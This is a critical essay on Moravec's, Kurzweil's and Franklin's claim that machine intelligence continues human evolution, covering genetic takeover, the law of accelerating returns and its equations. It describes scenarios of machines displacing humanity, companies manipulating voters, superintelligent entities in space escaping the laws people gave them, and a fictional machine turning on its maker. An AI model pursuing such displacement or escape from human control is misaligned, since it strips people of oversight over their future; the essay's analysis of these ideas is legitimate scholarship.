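# Kurzweil, Moravec and Franklin on machine intelligence as a continuation of human evolution

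## The claim and the three authors who made it

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that thinking machines are the next stage of human evolution. On this view, the process that turned single cells into animals, and animals into people, continued through language, tools and institutions, is now continuing in computers, and will eventually produce minds that surpass ours. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Stan Franklin all took up the idea in books of the 1980s and 1990s but disagreed about what it would mean for the human species. Moravec, a roboticist, expects machines to succeed us as our offspring. Kurzweil, an inventor, expects us to merge with them. Franklin, a mathematician who became a cognitive scientist, took the prospect seriously but doubted the dates, and suggested that humans might end up domesticated.

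The idea relies on a broad understanding of evolution. Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when its members vary, their successors resemble them, and some variants leave more successors than others. This definition doesn't require genes, or even life. Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, recognized this around 1867 in a talk to a Cambridge debating society. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of evolving machines, describes the talk. Marshall imagined a machine with a brain of wheels and connecting bands that could build others like itself. The copies would differ slightly by accident, those best at supplying themselves with fuel would tend to run longest, and natural selection would act on the machines.

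Cultural evolution is change over time in what people pass on by teaching, writing and making things rather than through genes. It differs from genetic evolution in that people learn from strangers as well as parents, pass on what they learned during their own lives, and can plan an improvement before trying it. Moravec thinks these differences affect the speed of the process much more than its nature. Moravec (1976) wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that both kinds of evolution involve trying large numbers of possibilities, selecting the best and combining successes from different lines, so that the overall process is "essentially the same". If planning instead makes technology a different sort of thing from Darwinian evolution, the history of life is a much weaker guide to the future of machines.

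The third notion is uploading, the copying or transfer of a particular person's mind into a computer. Nobody has done it to a human being. It matters here because it would let living people take part in a future that would otherwise belong to machines alone. Moravec (1989) explains the appeal in *After Life*. He writes that some people hope to live for eons and explore the universe, and that it would be disappointing to spend that time "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explained their discoveries in baby-talk.

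### Four propositions

The claim that machine intelligence continues human evolution is really four propositions:

1. Technology continues the process that produced us.
2. The machines will be our descendants, or they will be ourselves in another form.
3. They will surpass us.
4. We should welcome this.

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. Machines could surpass us without evolution being involved, since a company might build a superhuman reasoner by ordinary engineering. Ploughs, on the other hand, have a long history of variation and inheritance but have not surpassed human intelligence.

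The proposition about kinship is the most ambiguous of the four. A machine might count as our descendant merely because we made it, or because it carries on our culture. Saying that the machine is *one of us* makes the much stronger claim that some person now living will still exist when the machine is running. The weaker readings give people no reason to think they will personally be around to see the future.

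Moravec and Kurzweil use these propositions to support each other. Continuity with evolution is meant to show that machines are likely to surpass us, since a process that has run for billions of years and has sped up over time seems safer to extrapolate than a few good decades in electronics. They then appeal to kinship to make this prospect welcome, because parents don't usually resent it when their children outlive them. I would trust each step only as far as its own argument supports it, since a process can run for a very long time and then stall, and some children ruin their parents.

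### Moravec, Kurzweil and Franklin

Moravec was still a student at Stanford when he first set out the idea. In his research there, a large computer steered a cart with a television camera through obstacle courses by remote control. In the 1976 essay, which he revised in 1978, he already concludes that intelligent machines are the last step in "a revolution in the nature of life", and that cultural and technological evolution may completely replace the older kind based on DNA and random mutation. In 1980 he received his doctorate and joined the new Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

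Eight years later, Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) made the claim without the "may". The title is his name for intelligent machines regarded as humanity's offspring, and he argues that culture is taking over from genes. He expects machines to be as complex as we are within a century and eventually to transcend everything we know. In the "postbiological" world they inherit, intelligence and culture will no longer depend on living bodies, and the human race will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Despite the word "usurped", he presents this as good news. He writes that what awaits us "is not oblivion", and he closes the book by urging readers to help steer evolution towards minds that see further. A second book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999), extends his trend lines for computing power back to technologies older than the microchip and forward to a rapid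 spread of superintelligence.

Kurzweil came to the subject from building products. He made his name in the 1970s with a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, and later turned to music synthesizers. His four main books on the subject are *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He expects human minds to merge gradually with machine parts until the machine part does most of the thinking. In Moravec's *Robot* the machine becomes transcendent, while the subtitles of Kurzweil's last two main books are about humans: *When Humans Transcend Biology* (2005) and *When We Merge with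 AI* (2024).

Franklin took a longer route to machine intelligence. Graesser, Kugele and Strain record in *Academic World of Stan Franklin* that he earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1963, worked for years in topology, founded a journal in that field, and taught at Carnegie Mellon, leaving well before Moravec arrived. He returned home to Memphis in 1972 to chair the university's mathematics department and did not turn to intelligent systems until the mid-1980s. His later programs included one that assigned US Navy sailors to jobs, and LIDA, a software model of human cognition that draws on a psychological theory of consciousness.

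Franklin wrote *Artificial Minds* (1995) at the start of that second career. Unlike the other books, it mostly explains mechanisms. Paine, who taught artificial intelligence at Oxford, reviewed it as "a nice survey of recent work for the general reader". Its topics, according to the Brights' *Books by Brights*, include animal minds, genetic algorithms (programs that breed solutions to a problem by variation and selection) and Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", in which many simple processes together make a mind. Franklin's central thesis is that having a mind is a matter of degree, and that some artefacts may have a little of one. He treats what such artefacts might eventually do to the human species as a side question, while Moravec and Kurzweil make it their main subject.

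On the four propositions the three authors stand as follows.

| Proposition | Moravec | Kurzweil | Franklin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology continues the process that produced us | Yes: culture takes over from genes | Yes: one accelerating process runs through life and technology | Claims only that animal, human and artificial minds differ by degree |
| The machines will be our descendants or ourselves | Descendants, with uploading for people who want to join them | Ourselves, by merger | Commits himself to neither |
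| They will surpass us | Yes | Yes, and we will rise with them | A serious possibility, on doubtful dates |
| We should welcome this | Yes | Yes | Makes no such case; humans might end up domesticated |

Moravec and Kurzweil both accept every part of the claim that machine intelligence continues human evolution, and disagree only about how the machines will be related to us. Franklin commits himself to far less, so it would be a mistake to cite the three as a school. He believed in artificial minds, spent decades trying to build one, and expected them to become formidable, without committing himself to the view that evolution has a direction or that the outcome will be good for us.

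### Butler, Bernal and Campbell

The idea is older than computers. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, read *The Origin of Species* soon after it appeared, and on 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines", later collected in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler traces a "mechanical kingdom" from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, and says it has developed far faster than plants or animals ever did. He argues that usefulness to humans has done for machines what natural selection did for living things, and concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicts that humans will be to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and will probably live better for it, because the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

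Within four years of Darwin's book, Butler had set out the ideas of continuity, succession, surpassing and domestication, but he didn't welcome the prospect. His letter ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this is already impossible, our servitude has begun. It's hard to tell how much of it he meant, since a phrase like "fertile union between two steam engines" suggests he was enjoying himself. But he kept returning to the subject, and not always on the same side. In 1865 he published a second piece in the same newspaper, arguing that it is a mistake to "animalise" machines. He treated them instead as extra limbs, and called a human being with an umbrella, a watch and a railway ticket a "vertebrate machinate mammal". These two short articles already contain the disagreement between Moravec, who sees machines as our offspring, and Kurzweil, who sees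 us merging with them. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) returned to the darker view. In it, a philosopher warns that the slight consciousness of present machines offers no security, since a mollusc hasn't much either. Taylor and Dorin draw attention to the novel's picture of machines as parasites that breed by exploiting people's appetite for material gain.

J. D. Bernal, a British pioneer of crystallography, described the merger of humans and machines in detail in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He complains that a civilised worker's limbs are "mere parasites", taking nine-tenths of the energy from food. He proposes that after sixty to a hundred and twenty years of ordinary life, spent on dancing, poetry and love, a person should move into a rigid cylinder that houses the brain and connects its nerves to mechanical senses and limbs. Brains could then link up into compound minds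 that outlast their members. He asserts that even replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic one "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness", and later proposals for uploading minds rely on the same assumption. The biological inheritance would gradually disappear, leaving a new life with "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

Bernal thought his scheme, or something like it, had about an even chance. He was less sure that everyone would be included. He pictured scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, splitting off as in effect a new species. Everyone else would stay on an Earth that might become "a human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would not notice. His case for calling any of this evolution is thin. He wrote that "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", but conceded that unaltered people might get the same powers from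 responsive machines outside the body. He answered that the body must become the limiting factor "sooner or later", but gave no reason to think it would be soon. A later critic, in a web note headed *new man*, cited the concession and called the dead-end claim "balderdash".

The whole claim, including the welcome for humanity's machine successors, appears in John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution*, which *Amazing Stories* published in August 1932. Campbell, later an influential science fiction editor, was 22. In the year 2538, two million idle humans share the solar system with intelligent machines. Alien invaders arrive with a ray that kills everything living and leaves machines unharmed. The machines pool their knowledge to design a better machine, which designs a better one in turn, but they can save only two scientists. One of them, Roal, consoles the other by saying that "the children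 of men still live", in bodies that evolve overnight, while ours took thousands of years. A little later he says that "Man is gone, and it is better".

Campbell made that conclusion easy to accept by having the aliens do the killing. His machines stay loyal to the end, and nobody in the story has to choose between humans and the machines that succeed them. But one machine does turn on its maker. The machine F-2 builds its own successor, a globe of pure energy, which announces that it can exist alone and immediately fires on F-2. F-2 destroys it and tries again, this time successfully.

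Taylor and Dorin think such writings strongly foreshadow the modern debate about runaway machine intelligence, in which they name both Moravec and Kurzweil. They show a resemblance, but not that either man borrowed from Butler or Campbell. The earlier writers had no way to measure how far machines still had to go. Moravec supplied one in 1976, when he compared the work of the human visual system with that of a PDP-10, the standard computer in artificial intelligence laboratories at the time, and found the computer too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He thought electronics could close a gap of about that size in ten years.

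## Moravec's argument that culture is taking over from genes

If electronics closed the gap that Moravec had measured, machines would have enough power to think. They wouldn't necessarily replace people, since a clever machine might remain a tool, as the printing press has. To argue that machines would displace their makers, Moravec borrowed an idea from a theory about the origin of life, which holds that a similar displacement has happened before.

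### Cairns-Smith and the clay genes

Living cells store inherited information in nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and do most of their work with proteins. They need proteins to make nucleic acids and nucleic acids to make proteins, so it's hard to see how either could have come first. A. G. Cairns-Smith, an organic chemist at the University of Glasgow, thought this arrangement too complicated to have arisen from simple ingredients on the early Earth. In *Life's Crystal Code*, Mullen quotes his alternative, that "a simpler kind of evolution came first".

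He proposed that it took place in clay. Clay crystals grow in layers, which often contain irregularities, such as an atom of one metal where another would normally sit. Stewart and Erastova (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Layered Minerals in the Emergence and Preservation of Proto-Proteins*, explain that in Cairns-Smith's theory each new layer copies the pattern beneath it, and the layers then separate and go on growing. A crystal could therefore hold information and pass it on, with occasional mistakes. Patterns that helped a crystal to grow, or kept water from washing it away, would become more common through natural selection.

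Cairns-Smith (1982), in *Genetic Takeover*, describes what might have come next. Some of the mineral organisms began to use sunlight to make organic molecules, which might have benefited a clay by, for instance, forming a protective coating around it. Some of these molecules came to carry inherited information themselves, and for a time the same organism had both mineral and organic genes. The organic genes became better at carrying inherited information than the clay. Eventually they controlled everything, and the organism no longer needed its clay. A genetic takeover is this replacement of one carrier of inherited information by another that first developed as an aid to it.

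The evidence for clay genes is poor. Weiss claimed to have seen silicate clay replicate, but Stewart and Erastova report that the study could not be reproduced, and that tests of other minerals found no lasting transfer of information from the original crystal. The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry rejected the theory in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995; passage reprinted in Tyler, *A. G. Cairns-Smith*). They accepted that clay crystals multiply, but they knew of no convincing demonstration of heredity and saw no guarantee that evolving clay could have become complex enough to produce RNA.

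Moravec does not need the clay theory to be true, only the principle that a new carrier can develop under an old one and then outlast it. The physicist Paul Davies, whom Tyler also quotes, found very little experimental support for clay genes but thought that "the basic principle of genetic takeover is sound". The clay theory gives Moravec only the idea that such a takeover is possible and a name for it. A well-documented case might also have shown how long takeovers take, how often they fail, and what becomes of the old carrier.

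### From genes to machines

Cairns-Smith and Moravec both spoke at a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos in September 1987. Yaeger (1987), in *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM*, found Moravec nervous but funny, and thought the audience didn't appreciate his joke about "symbiotic flint arrowheads". The joke is close to Moravec's thesis, since people who hunt well with arrowheads eat better and make more arrowheads. Moravec published the paper as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989), after *Mind Children*, which presents Cairns-Smith's theory on its third and fourth pages.

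In *After Life*, Moravec estimates that the human genetic message contains about a billion bits, which blind trial and error took some three billion years to assemble. This process also produced nervous systems that can learn. He counts learning as a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can try a new behaviour without growing a new body. At first, whatever an animal learned died with it. Then some animals began to pass on discoveries by example, and people did so through language, which gave them a second line of inheritance alongside their genes. Foresight made this second inheritance evolve faster still, because people could reject a bad idea without trying it.

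People then began to store culture outside their brains. Our minds evolved to store the skills and memories of a Stone Age life, and in *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) lists the inventions that have helped people cope since: division of labour, poetry as an aid to memory, schools, written records, and lately machines that do some of our thinking for us. A large library holds more than any of its readers could know. But somebody still has to read the books, act on them and write new ones, so culture at this stage depends on people much as the early organic molecules depended on clay.

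The last step removes that dependence. Moravec writes in *Mind Children* that machines will sooner or later know enough to handle their own "maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement" without help. When they do, he writes, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". He predicts that our DNA "will find itself out of a job" as culture passes directly from one generation of machines to the next.

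Moravec has several reasons for thinking that machines would do the job better. Technology already rediscovers in years what took biological evolution millions of years. People also take a long time to train. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he complains that schooling can consume half a working lifetime and that some people never manage to adjust. When a person dies, their genes usually survive in children and other relatives, but Moravec calls death "devastating for our other half" because so much of what the person had learned is lost.

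Other readers of Cairns-Smith noticed the same possibility. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins thought it conceivable that a new takeover, with computers in the lead, would leave DNA far behind. Tim Tyler, who collected the comments on Cairns-Smith, later gave a talk on what he calls a memetic takeover. Memes are Dawkins's word for items of culture that people copy from one another. Tyler points out that the typewriter took over much of the pen's work, although its design owes very little to the pen's. He compares people working with computers to a horse and cart, half organism and half machine. He also states an assumption that the argument needs, which is that genes and culture will compete if they draw on the same limited resources.

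People could survive even if machines could manage entirely without them, just as horses have survived although cars don't need them. To get from DNA no longer being needed to the human race disappearing, Moravec has to show that the machines would use up what people live on and that nobody could stop them. His essays of the 1990s partly make this case, though they begin with an optimistic description of people retiring early.

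### Retirement on Earth, expansion into space

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expects robots to take over farming and manufacturing, leaving almost everyone to make a living by amusing other people. He doesn't think that could last, because service workers today get much of their money from customers who work in the primary industries, and robots won't go to shows or restaurants. Money would accumulate with the owners of the robot companies until the majority voted for a share of it. In the United States, he suggests, the government could tax the companies, pay out the proceeds through the social security system, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

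Moravec thinks people would take to a life without work. He argues that idleness suits us better than office work because hunter-gatherers in a good climate could feed themselves for several days with an afternoon of fishing or picking berries. His modern examples are Kuwait, where oil and foreign labour already did the job he assigns to robots, and Switzerland, which he admires for being prosperous and rather dull. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he admits that redistribution goes against his "free-market reflexes", but he sees no alternative, because there's little point in paying people to work harder when even the best can't match the machines.

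All this depends on the companies continuing to pay. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), a shorter version of the 1993 essay, describes how people might make them do so. Only humans would ever have the vote. Moravec has few qualms about this, since engineers can build robots to enjoy serving. People would also write the law into each company's software, in an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to suppress any that go wrong, and antitrust clauses would force overgrown companies to split.

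The voters look like the weak part of this system. Moravec predicts that companies competing for customers will develop ever more accurate models of human psychology and use them to manipulate people, "like adults redirecting toddlers", but he doesn't ask how that would affect the elections on which everybody's pension depends. Platt raised a different problem in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*. The police clauses are a second set of rules to deal with machines that have already broken the first, and Platt thought the whole arrangement unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people created it and that drafting these laws would be the great task of the twenty-first century.

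Moravec expects taxes and competition to push the machines off the planet. Large, dangerous facilities on Earth will face high taxes, but companies will need ever bigger research projects to stay in business. They will do the research in space, where energy is cheap and no one lives nearby. A small "seed" colony could turn an asteroid into a laboratory of almost any size. Some of the parent companies will later fail, and their research divisions will carry on with no owner, no customers and no voters to revise their rules. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

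In Moravec's account, people who stay on Earth could improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further, for example by converting to a robot body, would have to give up their pension, vote and legal standing as a human being, and leave the planet with a severance payment. Moravec calls both these former humans and the orphaned companies "Exes". Exes redesign themselves as they like, trade with one another, merge, and sometimes eat a neighbour that has fallen behind. Each may keep a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely alters, even as its design changes. Constitutions that work badly will disappear along with their owners, so constitutions will evolve over time and become "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

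Moravec changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about whether culture would escape Darwinian selection. In 1989 he wrote that culture would "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots". Four years later he wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", because even a superintelligence can't reliably foresee how something more complex than itself will behave. The later view is more plausible, but it makes the machines' inheritance from us less secure. If selection decides, their values will depend on what survives in space, whatever people taught them at the start. Moravec expects decency to survive because immortals with long memories will prefer to deal with trustworthy partners. That's a reasonable argument about how Exes might treat each other, but it applies less well to the pensioners on Earth, who would have very little to trade.

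Moravec's forecasts for humans became bleaker. In 1991 he predicted that meek humans would inherit the Earth as a nature preserve, which the machines would subsidise from space. Two years later he remarked that being eaten might be routine for people who "dally too long on slow Earth". In 1995, after describing how the machines would eventually return to use the planet for their own purposes, he told Platt that "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions", though he thought the end would be "swift and painless". He gave his projection at least a 50 percent chance of being right. The synopsis of *Robot* says that "tame" superintelligences might look after us "for a while", and that we should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". As consolation, he suggests that the machines will take an interest in their own origins and will have enough computing power to recreate human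 civilisation as a simulation.

### What survives a takeover

So the retirement is a stage before humans disappear. *Mind Children* had already put this bluntly, describing a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change". The culture outlives everyone except those who manage to convert themselves into machines. But a genetic takeover doesn't have to end like that, and the history of life probably contains one that ended differently.

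Many researchers think that RNA did the work of both genes and proteins before DNA existed. If so, DNA must later have taken over from RNA. In *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2015) simulated how this might have happened. Their model cells had an RNA chromosome and other RNA molecules that sped up the cell's reactions. They then switched on one more of these molecules, which converted RNA's building blocks into DNA's. They assumed that DNA was a hundred times less likely to break than RNA and was copied with a tenth as many errors.

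When the new molecule was as active as the others, the whole population collapsed because DNA used up material that the cells needed for their working RNA. When it was much less active, DNA and RNA chromosomes coexisted for a long time, but the cells tended to revert to RNA alone. The takeover became thorough when Ma and colleagues put RNA at a disadvantage, for instance by making it a poorer template for copies or more likely to break.

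DNA replaced RNA as the store of inheritance in this takeover, but RNA didn't disappear. Every living cell still depends on it for work that DNA doesn't do. The old carrier's survival seems to depend on whether it has another use. Moravec thinks humans would have none, since he expects robots to replace us "in every essential task". His conclusion that people will disappear therefore rests almost entirely on his forecast about robots rather than on the biology of takeovers.

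The collapsing cells suggest an outcome Moravec leaves out, that machines might crowd out people while still depending on them, and bring down both. We can't estimate how likely this is from a simulation of early chemistry, but the simulation does show that a better carrier of information may fail to take over, or may ruin the system that supports it.

Another difficulty is that the phrase "culture is taking over from genes" covers two different changes. People have come to adapt to the world mainly through culture instead of genetic change, and culture has started to move from brains into machines. The move from genes to culture began long before computers, and people have multiplied enormously since. It could go much further without anyone being replaced. Waring, of the University of Maine, and his colleague Wood have proposed a testable theory of this change, described in the magazine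 Nautilus. They suggest that people may become part of societal "superorganisms" that adapt through cultural change, and they propose ways to measure how quickly this is happening. Even if they're right, the superorganisms would consist of people. Moravec often presents evidence that culture is overtaking genes as though it supported his claim that machines are overtaking humans, which it doesn't.

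Moravec's case depends on whether culture can exist apart from the people who live it. In *The Universal Robot*, he concedes that our two forms of heredity are at present "inextricably linked". But he says that, measured by information, culture is already by far the larger part of us, and that the fully intelligent robot marks the point where it "can exist on its own, free of biological limits". His robots would practise the culture as well as store it, because they would learn our skills, share our goals and take on our values. Our biological inheritance would be kept in storage, "in libraries at least".

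If the robots really do have minds, this answers the objection that a culture needs somebody to live it, but it leaves open how much of our culture the robots would want. Much of human culture depends on having a body. A machine might know everything about cooking, courtship and funerals without having any reason to take part in them. These parts of the culture would probably survive only as stored records, like DNA, while mathematics and engineering carried on. Moravec's measure doesn't reflect this difference, because a bit of information from a lullaby counts the same as one from a circuit diagram.

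The rest of Moravec's story makes the problem worse. On Earth, human customers influence how the robots develop, because a company that can't interest them goes out of business. The orphaned companies in space have no human customers, and Moravec expects the laws people gave them to matter less and less as they alter themselves. After enough redesigns, the culture spreading through the solar system might owe little to ours. Human cultures also change beyond recognition over thousands of years, as Moravec could reply, but the people who change them still get hungry, fall in love and grow old, which is largely why we can still follow a story from ancient Greece.

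### How complete the takeover was by late 2026

Moravec argues that the takeover will be complete when machines can improve, reproduce and maintain themselves without help. By late 2026 they had come furthest with improvement, as AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of the research behind new models.

Improving an AI system involves deciding what to try and judging whether it worked, as well as writing code. People still made many of those decisions, but machines were doing a substantial part of the work of designing their successors, which no machine was doing when *Mind Children* came out.

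AI models can reproduce far faster than any animal, because anyone with the files and a suitable computer can copy one. But the copy needs chips to run on, much as a virus needs a cell. The most advanced chips come from a small number of factories, where engineers and technicians maintain extremely delicate equipment that other specialists built, using parts and materials from many countries. AI can help design a chip and run a production line, but it can't yet build, equip and supply a chip factory without a great many people doing the physical work.

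Maintenance depends on people too. They build the power stations that supply the data centres, connect them to the grid, and mend the lines after a storm. When a cooling pump or a circuit board fails, a technician usually has to replace it. Robots do much of the repetitive work in some factories, but people install and repair the robots.

Moravec's condition for the takeover is that machines need no human help, so it isn't met as long as even one indispensable job requires people. An AI that did all of its own research but none of its own repairs would stop working soon after people stopped repairing it. Rapid progress in self-improvement therefore doesn't show that the takeover is nearly complete.

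The machines' dependence on humans protects people less than it might seem to. Moravec's condition for a complete takeover is that machines could survive without humans, regardless of who is in charge. Butler imagined people feeding and mending the machines indefinitely, as well-kept servants. Moravec's takeover would never be complete in Butler's world, because the machines would always need help, yet humans would have lost control of their future. In Moravec's own retirement plan, robots can do every essential job, but the retired humans still tell them what to do for as long as the robots' built-in laws hold.

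## Kurzweil's argument that evolution accelerates towards a merger

Moravec's story ends with machines that can manage without people, but Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines before then. He argues mainly that technology is improving so fast that human brains will fall hopelessly behind unless machinery becomes part of them.

### The law of accelerating returns

The argument in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) runs roughly like this:

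1. Evolution works by positive feedback, because the more capable methods that come out of one stage go into making the next.
2. Progress therefore speeds up exponentially, and so do its "returns", such as speed and cost-effectiveness.
3. A process that becomes more effective attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.
4. Biological evolution is a process of this kind, and so is technology, which is both "an outgrowth of" and "a continuation of" biological evolution.
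5. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out of room. A new method then takes over, and the growth continues.

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Feedback can produce such growth. DNA gave evolution a record of what had worked, and engineers use existing computers to design new ones. But if each generation of tools helps the next a little less than the one before did, progress continues without being exponential.

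Kurzweil's claim about resources fits an economy better than it fits biology. Investors put more money into an industry that is doing well, but a forest doesn't get more sunlight when the species in it improve. Calling machine intelligence a "continuation" of evolution also needs more support than calling it an "outgrowth". Evolved brains produced both steam engines and poems, but we can't infer from that how fast either will improve.

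Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth usually stops, as it did when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He replies that an evolutionary process makes its own main resource, the order it has already built up, and that limits on matter and energy won't constrain growth this century. Each method of computing follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off, and the next method picks up from there. He counts five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains of Kurzweil that "you name it, he'll plot it on a log scale". Aaronson shares Kurzweil's ethical outlook but not his optimism about such curves.

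Four successful handovers in one industry are some evidence that a fifth will come, but weaker evidence about technology in general. Airliners got much faster until about 1960 and then stopped improving in speed, and Concorde, which looked like the next method, retired in 2003 without a successor. In 2001 Kurzweil applied his law to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he states it chiefly for information technologies. That version is easier to defend, but the history of life supports it much less.

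Kurzweil estimates that technical progress doubles its speed every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000. He gets that total by counting each decade at the speed it reaches by its end. Smooth doubling would give a figure closer to 15,000. Neither figure is a measurement, because Kurzweil has no unit of progress apart from the dates of inventions that somebody has judged important.

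### The six epochs

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extends the process back to the big bang. He divides history into six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the one before.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | In the structure of atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | In DNA |
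| 3. Brains | In patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | In designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | In a technology base that has absorbed the methods of biology, including human thought |
| 6. The universe wakes up | In matter and energy everywhere, saturated with intelligence |

The last two rows are predictions. The first four describe things that happened, but calling all of them evolution requires an unusual definition. Atoms don't leave offspring that resemble them, so natural selection had nothing to work on in the first epoch. Kurzweil instead defines evolution as "a process of creating patterns of increasing order". By that definition, the tapeworm's ancestors weren't evolving when they lost their gut, although biologists regard the loss as ordinary natural selection. The definition also guarantees that evolution has a direction, regardless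 of the fossil evidence.

### The equations

Kurzweil supports the law with a short model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. With a and b as constants:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Combining the two gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows in proportion to the amount already there, like money at compound interest. The solution is W = W₀ exp(abt), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Kurzweil leaves out W₀. Strictly, his equations then have only one solution, in which knowledge is always zero, but including W₀ easily fixes this.

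The records he had collected for 49 calculating machines rose faster than a plain exponential, so he adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate g. Knowledge now grows at the rate bNV. If N starts at 1, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(ab/g)(exp(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Kurzweil instead prints a solution that raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to a multiple of t again, which amounts to exp(t²) with some constants. In that formula the growth rate rises linearly, whereas he says it rises exponentially. The slip makes his case look weaker than his assumptions allow, but it doesn't affect his dates, because he takes those from a separate double exponential curve fitted to the machines.

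The model's result depends almost entirely on the assumption of proportionality, which means that a given amount of computing adds as much to knowledge when people know a great deal as when they know little. To test this, suppose that spending is constant and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W raised to some power p. In Kurzweil's basic model, p is 1. The table gives the time each doubling takes, in units chosen so that W and its growth rate both start at 1.

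| p | First doubling | Second | Third | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | Growth continues, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | W becomes infinite at time 1 |

If p is below 1, exponential spending produces only ordinary exponential growth in the long run, and that lasts only as long as the budget keeps growing. Double exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1.

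Moravec thought Kurzweil was too cautious. In a 1999 email, which appears in More and Kurzweil's *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he pointed out that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. A better sorting method might halve the work, a simpler processor design might double what the same circuits can do, and a new kind of circuit might double the number that fit on a chip. Computing power (V) would then grow exponentially with knowledge (W). If V = exp(W), the equations give V = −1/t, where time t is negative and rises towards zero, and computing power becomes infinite when t reaches zero.

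Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, as Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains. Kurzweil uses the word more loosely, for a coming period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He and Moravec agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. Moravec then tried weaker versions of his assumption, and most of them still produced an infinity. Kurzweil also got an infinity when he let resources grow in step with knowledge. He remarked on "how easily the formulas can produce a mathematical singularity", but found that outcome hard to imagine, so he assumed that the formulas stop just short of it.

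That is a sensible assumption about the physical world, but it means Kurzweil couldn't use the model to predict how fast knowledge would grow. He and Moravec tried several relations between knowledge and computing power that implied very different futures, and they had no measurements of knowledge to help them choose between them.

### Whether understanding gets harder

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), written by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves for *Technology Review*, argued that a "complexity brake" causes diminishing returns in science. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories to take the next step. The main example was the brain, which Allen had founded an institute to study. Evolution has shaped its circuits for particular jobs, so understanding one may help very little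 with the next. Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware would keep improving. But they doubted that anyone could write the software for a human-level mind without first understanding how minds work, and they saw no sign that this understanding was doubling at regular intervals. The neuroscientist David Linden has similarly complained that Kurzweil confuses collecting data about the brain with gaining insight into it.

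Kurzweil answered Allen the same year in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that giving every circuit in the brain a separate design would take far more information than the genome can hold, so the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times. The cerebellum, for instance, contains one small module in billions of copies. He had already given figures for this argument in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), where he put the human genome at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression and concluded that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself.

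This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit is unique, but a weaker one to the claim that understanding gets harder, because a short recipe can produce something very difficult to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people studied the game for well over two thousand years without exhausting it. The biologist P. Z. Myers has added that the genome doesn't completely describe the brain, because it works only inside a cell, in a developing embryo, through protein interactions that the sequence doesn't specify.

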